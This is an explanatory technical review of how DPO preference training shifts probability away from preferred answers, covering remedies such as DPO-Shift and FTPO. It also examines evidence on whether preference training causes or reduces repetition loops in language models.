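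The largest drop in the table was harmless because the probability moved to lower-case versions of the same word. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but by the last step the probability of "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one. The harmful shifts came from pairs of answers with similar meanings. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

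Even these harmful shifts were mostly temporary. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among OLMo-1B's biggest gainers, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. By step 100, Llama-3-8B's "Sure" had recovered from its low point to 0.86 above its level before DPO. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the three biggest gainers in only one of ten runs. Temporary shifts could still matter in practice, because developers usually train on each pair only once or a few times.

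### Where the probability goes

The geometry of the model's last layer helps explain why "Yes" can gain from a comparison between "No" and "Never". A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. Suppose that DPO on a one-token pair moves the hidden state along the difference $d = v_w - v_l$ between the two tokens' unembeddings. Every token's logit then changes in proportion to $v_z \cdot d$, and the preferred token's log probability changes at the rate

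$$v_w \cdot d - \sum_z \pi(z)\, v_z \cdot d$$

The preferred token becomes less likely if its logit rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average logit. This is more likely to happen when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar unembeddings, or when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point along the difference between those two unembeddings.

Suppose the preferred token has the unembedding (2, 1), the dispreferred token (2, 0) and a third token (0, 3). Their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which correspond to a hidden state of about (4.3, 2.4). The preferred unembedding minus the dispreferred one is (0, 1). Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction adds 1 to the preferred token's logit, nothing to the dispreferred token's and 3 to the third token's.

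| Distance moved | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third token | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.027 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The loss falls throughout, yet after two units the most likely token is one outside the pair. The first coordinate is the same for both tokens in the pair, so subtraction removes it. If that coordinate represented a negative meaning, which "No" and "Never" share, the difference would contain none of it, and a token without that meaning could gain the most. The preferred token's probability first rises slightly, to 0.904, and declines only when the third token has become likely enough to raise the average.

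Razin and colleagues split the real difference into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and tokens. For Gemma-2B, with "No" preferred over "Never", the lengths were 3.14 for the perpendicular part and 0.16 for the other.

The example changes only the hidden state, whereas real training also changes the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that training the unembeddings alone can never make the preferred token less likely in this one-prompt setting. With the example's numbers and the same learning rate for both, the upward push from the unembeddings would outweigh the downward push from the hidden state. The example therefore shows how displacement can arise but is not evidence of how often it does. The proof also implies that the squeezing effect, in which already likely tokens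 gain most when training pushes another token down, cannot by itself explain displacement.

Training on several prompts adds another cause. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that a pair from one prompt can make the preferred token of another less likely, even if the two pairs share no tokens. This happens because different prompts have similar hidden states, so making a token more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after others. A favored opening word might spread across unrelated prompts in this way, but this is an inference from the theorem, and they did not measure it.

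### Does DPO stop raising the preferred answer?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, attribute displacement to the size of DPO's gradients. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the two derivatives have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

As the dispreferred answer becomes rare, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that answer's probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred answer shrinks to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing dispreferred answers, and that preferred answers also become less likely because the two share tokens.

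The first part of this argument depends on the choice of variable, as Liu and colleagues' argument about length did. With respect to log probability, neither derivative outgrows the other, and both shrink as the gap grows. With respect to probability, the derivative for a rare answer is very large because a tiny absolute change in a tiny probability is a large relative change. Yan and colleagues themselves find, in an appendix, that the gradients on individual tokens have a similar scale for both answers. Tokens shared by the two answers remain a plausible cause of the preferred answer becoming less likely, and they are one source of the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$.

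In their toy experiment, a small network assigned probabilities to ten answers for each of four prompts. Four answers were preferred, four were dispreferred and two never appeared in the training pairs. During DPO, the preferred answers first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen answers gained. The decline was milder when the answers in the pairs each started at a probability of 0.12 than when they started at 0.02.

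### Measuring how similar two answers are

For answers of more than one token, the outcome also depends on the hidden states at every position. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement depends on the dot products between the preferred answer's hidden states and the dispreferred answer's, and on those among the preferred answer's own. Each dot product has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so the researchers set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

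$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. The formula has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer's probability to fall in one training step, but with hidden states in place of gradients. A high score means the preferred answer is likely to lose probability.

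Because setting every coefficient to one is a crude simplification, Razin and colleagues tested the score. They scored pairs from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and formed five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset and recorded how the log probability of that subset's preferred answers changed.

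On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred answers became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Two simpler measures failed to identify the harmful pairs. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the other was the dot product of the two answers' final hidden states.

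CHES also depends heavily on length. Suppose that every hidden state were the same vector of length one. The score would then be

$$n_w\,(n_l - n_w)$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens. A 100-token answer preferred to a 150-token one would score 5,000, and the reverse would score −7,500. Real hidden states are not identical, but for Llama-3-8B more than 99% of the dot products between two answers' hidden states on UltraFeedback were positive. High-scoring pairs therefore tend to have a longer dispreferred answer.

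In one of OLMo-1B's highest-scoring pairs, the dispreferred answer is a workout plan that gets stuck repeating a line about bench presses. In one of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the dispreferred answer is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe. The comparison did not include difference in length as a measure, so it doesn't show how much of CHES's success comes from length.

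### Training to refuse, and complying instead

The most serious case of displacement occurred when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

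On those prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. In one case, where a user asks for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both of its answers before training but wrote the email afterwards.

The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These comparisons resemble "No" over "Never" in that both answers have the desired property, so the comparison doesn't train the model to keep it. But training only on pairs without refusals also produced displacement and lowered the refusal rate.

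Razin and colleagues used a high learning rate, 50 times the one in their other DPO experiments. For each model, they tried five rates and chose the highest that still reduced the loss over one pass through the data. A lower rate might have done less damage, and they don't suggest that DPO usually has this effect.

### When displacement is harmless

DPO often improves a model while making preferred answers less likely. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the average log probability of preferred answers in the UltraFeedback test set. Yet it raised scores on the MT-Bench chat test from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama 3 8B and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen2 7B.

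The RLHF objective can even require the preferred answer to become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At a β of 1, the ideal model gives them probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. A rater who saw only the first two would prefer the second, but the ideal model makes that answer a third as likely as before because the third is much better. But with DPO, a comparison between the first two answers doesn't train the model to move probability to the third, so the probability may go to a better answer or a worse one.

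Displacement should do the most harm when few answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct, and they cite reports that DPO lowers scores on these tasks. But Yan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems include a counterexample. They trained the models Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on four combinations of preferred and dispreferred answers. The preferred answers came from either the 33B model or the dataset's solutions, and the dispreferred answers came from either the 33B model or an older Qwen model.

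| Source of preferred answer | Source of dispreferred answer | Change in preferred answer's log probability per token (13B) | Full marks, 13B | Full marks, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | 26.8% | 46.6% |

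The preferred answers became less likely only when both answers came from Baichuan2-33B, and this combination gave the best scores for both models. Their probability fell only slightly, by about 5% per token for the 13B model and 0.3% for the 33B model. A correct solution can also be worded in many ways, so probability can move from one solution to another that is just as correct. The source of the answers probably affected the scores in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that displacement helped.

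### Giving the preferred answer more weight

Most remedies change the loss so that the preferred answer counts for more than the dispreferred one. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive, or DPOP, in 2024. With $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ as the changes in the two answers' log probabilities since the start of training, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\delta_w - \delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\delta_w)\,]\big)$$

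The last term is zero unless the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. In the opening example, where the two answers fall by 10 and 40, a λ of 5 would raise the loss from 0.05 to 2.1.

A simpler remedy adds an SFT term that rewards the preferred answer's likelihood directly:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Pang, Yuan and colleagues used such a term in 2024 for training on reasoning tasks, and Meta used one in training Llama 3.

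Yan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of the dispreferred answer instead. The first group calls its method Flex-DPO and the second DPO-Shift, but with a fixed weight $f$ the two have the same loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\delta_w - f\,\delta_l\,]\big), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

Yan and colleagues write it with separate values of β for the two answers. They use 0.1 for the preferred answer and 0.08 for the dispreferred one, which corresponds to an $f$ of 0.8.

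In a single training step, all these methods move the weights along $g_w - f g_l$ for some $f$ below 1, though their step sizes differ. In the earlier example, with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), an $f$ of 0.5 stops the preferred answer from falling, but the gap grows by only 0.5 instead of 2. The methods also differ in when they give the preferred answer extra weight. DPOP does so only while that answer is below its starting probability. The added likelihood term keeps pushing the preferred answer up even after the model ranks the pair confidently, while in DPO-Shift the pushes on both answers fade as the loss falls.

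Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for one step. When the gradients overlap, a lower $f$ makes the preferred answer more likely than ordinary DPO would, but usually leaves a smaller gap. In their experiments, preferred answers likewise became more likely as $f$ decreased from 0.95 to 0.5, but the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly.

Setting $f$ above 1 is dangerous because training can then lower the loss by making both answers less likely. If both answers' log probabilities fall by 100, DPO's loss does not change. The same fall raises the loss when $f$ is 0.95 but lowers it when $f$ is 1.05. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

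### Do the new losses improve the answers?

DPO-Shift reduces displacement. Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred answers in the UltraFeedback test set with $f$ at 0.95, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The typical token of a preferred answer therefore had a probability of about 22% under DPO-Shift and 5% under DPO.

This barely affected quality. At the same $f$ of 0.95, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below its 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen2 7B scored 6.88, the same as with DPO. Of the 16 settings Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. Only two beat it on both models, and those varied $f$ between 0.95 and 1 during training. With so many settings and such small differences, some of the wins are likely due to chance.

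They also report that DPO-Shift usually won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1. But the judging criteria included how close each model's answer was to a reference answer from the dataset. That favors a method designed to make the dataset's preferred answers more likely.

Yang and colleagues compared outputs and found that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful than DPO-Shift's. They give no lengths, so this is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, some of the length that DPO adds may come from displacement, as probability moves to answers outside the data.

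Flex-DPO's gains were also small. After Flex-DPO, 30.1% of Baichuan2-33B's answers to one set of mathematics problems earned full marks, compared with 29.9% after DPO. On another set, the figures were 81.2% and 80.2%. The sets had 2,000 and 1,072 problems, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. In poem writing, performance improved as the dispreferred answer's β fell from 0.1 to about 0.08, then worsened as β fell further. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very low value turns DPO into something like SFT on the preferred answers.

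### Choosing clearer pairs

The alternative is to keep DPO's loss and remove the pairs that cause displacement, which Razin and colleagues tested on the refusal task. They normalized CHES for length and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 of 370. They also tried the added likelihood term, and a separate set of pairs in which people had labeled one answer a refusal and the other compliance. The middle columns give the average change in the preferred answers' log probability.

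| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the added term |

The added term ended displacement, but filtering raised refusal rates more, even though the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals. The log probability of preferred answers is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, and developers also need to check what the model writes instead.

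Filtering mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, which are the pairs one would intuitively blame. But the filtered set was so small that the model also had far less training. None of the four conditions used a random 5% of the pairs, which would have separated the effect of choosing pairs well from the effect of training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with ordinary instructions, where discarding most of the data could do more harm.

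### Can a correction for length make displacement worse?

Pairs with a longer dispreferred answer score high on CHES. Several corrections for verbosity add such pairs or give them more influence, so these corrections might worsen displacement. This is an inference, because the experiments with CHES did not add pairs to correct a length bias, and the experiments on length described earlier did not include results on displacement.

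The formula for a single DPO step suggests why the preferred answer could become less likely. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a longer dispreferred answer tends to have a larger gradient. If the dispreferred answer's gradient pointed in the same direction as the preferred answer's but were twice as large, the step would lower the preferred answer's probability by as much as the preferred answer's gradient alone would have raised it.

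An earlier result fits this explanation. When Lu and colleagues used DPO to train models only on pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, the models' benchmark scores collapsed. SamPO prevented most of the collapse. It uses the same number of tokens from each answer, which would reduce the longer answer's influence on the shared weights. But displacement is only one possible cause of the collapse.

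Filtering by ordinary CHES would instead strengthen the length bias in the remaining data, because it would remove many pairs in which the shorter answer won and keep many in which the longer one did. Razin and colleagues avoided this by dividing out length. A developer who wants shorter answers could take the pairs in which the shorter answer won and use the adjusted score to keep those whose answers differ clearly in content.

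## Does preference training cause repetition loops or cure them?

There is evidence for both. DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred answers, and that probability can shift to tokens the model already favored. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and suggest that it makes models repeat themselves. Developers have also used preference training to remove loops and measured large reductions. The result depends largely on which tokens the training makes less likely.

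### Pushing down an unlikely token

A model converts its logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log probability of a token $y$ changes the logits to

$$z' = z - \eta\,(e_y - p)$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for $y$ and 0 for every other token. The logit of $y$ falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and the logit of each other token rises by $\eta$ times its own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest boost. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$ other than $y$,

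$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}$$

so the likelier one always gains on the other. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and takes one step with $\eta$ at 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.8 percentage points but raises A's by 8.3, with the other 7.5 points coming from B and C. Four more steps of the same size bring A to 97%, although D never had more than 1%. Pushing down A instead flattens the distribution.

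If token A begins another copy of a phrase, and the rest of the phrase always follows, increasing A's probability from 60% to 97% raises the expected number of further copies from 1.5 to about 33. But if A is the token that ends the loop, the same squeezing makes loops rarer. The calculation also keeps the order of all tokens other than D, so greedy decoding would pick A both before and after the squeezing. In this simple form, the squeezing effect can prolong loops when a program samples from the model, but it can't create one under greedy decoding.

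DPO also pushes up the preferred answer, which can cancel the effect. If the two tokens in a pair follow exactly the same text, the terms in $p$ drop out:

$$z' = z + \eta\,(e_w - e_l)$$

When C is preferred to D, A falls from 60% to 52%. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts differ, as they do after the first token where two answers diverge.

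### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers, ChatGPT's rewordings of both, answers to unrelated questions, and strings of random words. Under DPO, all of these eventually became less likely.

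The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. The researchers added up the log probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in a preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a 100-token answer, that would raise the typical top token's probability from about 32% to 53%.

Other answers also lost probability faster when the model had more SFT before DPO. This fits the theory, because longer SFT on preferred answers leaves the dispreferred ones less likely.

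The experiments show that DPO can sharpen a model, but the evidence that this causes loops is much weaker. Ren and Sutherland say only that a sharper model might repeat phrases. For the repetition itself, they cite Holtzman and colleagues, whose GPT-2 model had no preference training.

Their proposed fix provides a little more evidence. They ran SFT on the dispreferred answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer push down such unlikely text. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, this weakened the sharpening. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more than half of its comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

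Both models still produced some degenerate, repetitive answers, but Ren and Sutherland found them less common in the model with the fix. Both models had been through DPO, so comparing them can't show whether DPO made loops more common than they were after SFT.

### Repeated endings in Llama 3

Chat models use formatting tokens to mark where a turn begins and ends. According to Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, when these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model could repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly.

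Meta's researchers suspected that DPO's contrastive loss was the cause. The preferred and rejected answers contain the same formatting tokens, so the loss pushes the probability of those tokens up and down at the same time. The researchers fixed this by masking the tokens, or leaving them out of the loss for both answers.

The two pushes on the end token need not cancel, because the token follows different text in each answer. Making it less likely after a dispreferred answer could teach the model to keep writing after its answer is complete, when it is likely to repeat its last sentence. Making the token more likely elsewhere could cause the sudden stops. This would explain both the loops and the stops, but it is an inference.

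### Loops as the dispreferred answer

Preference pairs can also train a model directly against looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a small reasoning model whose developers used looping answers as the rejected responses in preference pairs. On a set of representative prompts, 15.7% of responses looped after mid-training (a late phase of pretraining) and 15.0% after SFT. DPO cut the share to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut it to 0.4%.

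Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used the same approach on a system that explains the code behind financial transactions. Loops affected 75% to 80% of its batch runs, and work that normally took 28 minutes could take 40 to 160. The model repeated business rules, method names or the closing lines of diagrams.

For each type of loop, they paired a correct answer with versions that repeated a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They report that DPO took 15 to 18 GPU hours per type, significantly reduced all three types and brought processing times back to normal.

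Changes to decoding helped less consistently. A presence penalty worked only for the business rules. Beam search eliminated all loops when it stopped as soon as it had enough finished candidates, but when it kept searching, 60% of runs still looped.

The softmax formula suggests why training against loops need not cause squeezing. Once a loop is running, self-reinforcement has pushed the probability of each repeated token close to 1. A step against a token with a probability of 0.95 lowers its logit by only $0.05\eta$ and hardly moves the others, while a step against a token with a probability of 0.01 lowers its logit by $0.99\eta$. Most of the learning should therefore happen near the start of the loop, where other tokens still have substantial probability.

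Ren and Sutherland's warning concerns text that the model would hardly ever write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred answers that the model can already easily tell apart from preferred ones. It blames poorly controlled training against these answers, not preference optimization itself.

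### Training on a single token

If most of the useful learning happens where a loop begins, training could skip the rest of the answer, as Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) does. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to reduce stock phrases in fiction. The name "Elara", for instance, was about 85,000 times as common in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

Their method begins with a sampler that checks the output for phrases on a banned list. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It can suppress 8,000 patterns without making the writing worse, but the backtracking cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%.

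Each correction also provides a training example. If the model writes "Once upon a time, Princess Elara", then "Elara" becomes the rejected token, and plausible alternatives at that point, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", become the chosen ones.

FTPO trains the model to prefer the chosen tokens $C$ to the rejected token $r$. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centered models that used the method against loops, gives the main term as

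$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c\,\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_c - m)\big], \qquad \Delta_c = z_c - z_r, \qquad w_c = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

This resembles the reward model's loss, with logits in place of scores and a margin $m$. The weight $w_c$ falls to zero once a chosen token leads by the margin. Two further terms keep the model close to its starting point:

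$$\lambda\,\underset{j \notin T}{\text{mean}}\,\big(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \lambda_t\,\underset{j \in T}{\text{mean}}\,\max\big(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\,0\big)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected token and the chosen ones. Their logits can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, while any change to another token's logit is penalized. The Jais developers set $m$ to 2, $\tau$ to 0.5, $\lambda$ to 0.4 and $\lambda_t$ to 0.05.

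Suppose the rejected token's logit starts 1 point above a chosen token's. The pair's weight is then 1. It drops to 0.5 when the chosen token leads by 1 point and to zero when it leads by 2, where the chosen token is 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. DPO would still give the pair 85% of its original weight at that point, because with a β of 0.1, the 3-point change in the pair's log odds produces an implicit reward gap of only 0.3.

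The penalty on other tokens also counteracts likelihood displacement, because gains by tokens outside the pair raise the loss at the position being trained. FTPO also spreads the probability taken from an overused token over several alternatives, which reduces the risk that one of them becomes overused instead.

### The same pairs under DPO

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same preference pairs, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns and kept GPT-5's grades for writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. A simpler method, which bans the first token of every listed pattern, reduced quality to 28 points with the longest list.

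They say that DPO and token banning caused severe repetition, spelling and grammar errors, and incoherence. So preference training meant to stop a model from reusing phrases across stories can make it repeat itself within a single story. This is more direct evidence against DPO than the sharpening that Ren and Sutherland measured, though it comes from an unusual kind of training.

DPO's lack of a stopping point and its weak control over the rest of the vocabulary are more likely causes here than the squeezing effect. Both tokens in each pair follow the same text, so their effects on all other tokens' logits should cancel. The comparison changed several parts of the loss at once, so it can't separate the two likely causes.

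### From stock phrases to loops

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* applied FTPO to repetition loops. Liquid AI had a model answer difficult prompts at low temperature and looked for passages that repeated at least four times and covered at least 60 characters. It used the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token and up to 20 plausible alternatives as the chosen tokens.

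In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often began a loop were "the" (11.4% of cases), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%) and "Wait" (2.6%). Suppressing these words too strongly makes a reasoning model reason worse, so the developers reduced the share of the most common ones in the training pairs.

Loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses in that model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Test scores rose too, because loops no longer kept the models from giving answers. Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures. Afterwards it scored best with nearly greedy decoding, which suggests that the extra randomness had mainly helped it escape loops.

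The Jais developers then used FTPO on much larger models, with 10,530 to 11,486 pairs per model. They tested every stage of training on 3,061 new prompts at three fairly low temperatures. The figures are the percentage of responses with a loop.

| Model size (parameters) | Before SFT | After SFT | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5 | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
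| 3.7 billion | 9.1 | 15.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 billion | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 32 billion | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 36 billion | 5.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 375 billion | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 8.2 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

SFT made loops more common in all six models, and the two later stages made them rarer. Imitation can therefore add loops, as in Pipis and colleagues' account of reasoning models. But the "before SFT" column isn't a clean baseline, because the Jais developers started from finished chat models, the smaller of which had already been through FTPO, and gave them more pretraining.

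FTPO also made looping depend much less on temperature. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. After FTPO, it looped in between 1.1% and 1.9% of responses at all three temperatures tested.

These tests used the same loop detector that had selected the training examples, so a model that learned to repeat an idea in new words would count as cured. FTPO also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on Arabic benchmarks by about two points, which is some reassurance.

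### Why reinforcement learning didn't bring the loops back

The final stage of Jais 3 used no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective kept the model close to its starting point. Loops still became rarer in every model, whereas they should have returned if strong optimization alone caused them. The rewards may explain the decrease.

On mathematics and code problems, an answer that runs into the length limit scores zero, and a looping response usually does run into it. On instruction-following tasks, the reward includes a penalty of up to 0.4 for repetition and can't exceed −0.5 if the repetition is severe. Each response then gets a positive or negative push according to how its reward compares with the average of 16 attempts at the same prompt:

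$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

If 4 of 16 attempts loop and score 0 while the other 12 score 1, the average is 0.75. Training then makes each looping attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each successful one more likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts loop and score 0, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Removing most loops beforehand may therefore make this stage more effective, though the Jais developers didn't compare that order with another.

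The method is weak against loops because it divides each response's effect on training by its length in tokens. A 16,000-token loop gets one sixteenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token wrong answer gets.

The model generates all these responses itself during training, so tokens to which it assigns very low probability seldom appear in them. Squeezing should therefore be milder than when the responses come from another source. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to this kind of reinforcement learning and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

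### Unlikelihood training, revived

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues used against loops in 2019, pushes hardest on high-probability tokens, because the derivative of its loss, $-\log(1-p)$, with respect to the unwanted token's logit is $p$. For a loss that lowers $\log p$, as DPO does on the dispreferred side, the derivative is $1-p$, so the push is strongest on low-probability tokens.

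| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from lowering log p | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Unlikelihood training acts most strongly on a loop that is well under way and hardly at all on tokens the model was unlikely to produce, so it avoids the case where squeezing is worst. But like DPO, it doesn't specify good alternatives, whereas FTPO does.

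*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added this loss to self-distillation. In self-distillation, a student model writes a solution, and a frozen copy of the same model, which can see the reference answer, acts as the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students trained this way sometimes repeated similar steps until they reached the length limit.

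Others stopped too soon. In a diagnostic test, the teacher solved 210 problems that the student got wrong, and in 93 of these the student's solution was shorter than the teacher's. When the researchers removed the end token from those 93 solutions and had the teacher continue them, the teacher reached the correct answer in 34. A general penalty on length would make such failures worse.

He and colleagues therefore added two terms. One trains the student to match the teacher's total probability of stopping at every position. The other applies unlikelihood to repeated passages that the model had produced before training. They look for a segment that appears at least three times and use its third occurrence to choose the passage to penalize. Liquid AI targets the first repeat instead. The derivatives suggest why both can work. Unlikelihood still has a large gradient once a loop is established,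 while FTPO's chosen tokens have to be plausible continuations, which are easier to find early on.

Together, the two terms raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 4.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.7 for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Qwen3-8B, compared with ordinary self-distillation. He and colleagues report that each term reduced the fault it was designed to fix. None of this training used preferences, so it shows that loops can be reduced without them.

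### What decides the outcome

The evidence that preference training cures repetition loops is stronger than the evidence that it causes them. Liquid AI and the Jais developers counted loops before and after training and found large drops. As for evidence that it causes them, Ren and Sutherland measured sharpening rather than loops, Meta described a fault that masking a few tokens corrected, and Paech and colleagues observed repetition after an unusual form of DPO. None of this shows that ordinary DPO on whole answers usually makes loops more common.

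The clearest way for preference training to cure repetition loops is to penalize them, either by marking looping answers as dispreferred or by giving them a low reward. Ordinary preference data do this only when a dispreferred answer happens to contain a loop. Otherwise the pairs don't directly discourage loops, and if training sharpens the model's output distribution, that could help or hurt depending on whether repeating was already the most likely continuation.

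Liquid AI found that even FTPO often created new loops if training went on too long. Stopping when the chosen tokens had become more likely than the rejected one in only 35% of cases typically cut the share of responses with loops from 20–30% to 1–2%, with little harm to the model. Removing one set of loops can expose others that begin with different tokens, so the developers sometimes collect new examples and train again.

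Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro repeated tool calls, but this doesn't show whether preference training causes repetition loops or cures them. Wu and colleagues report that the rate of repetition varied with the software that ran the model as an agent. They don't trace the fault to preference training or to any other stage of training.

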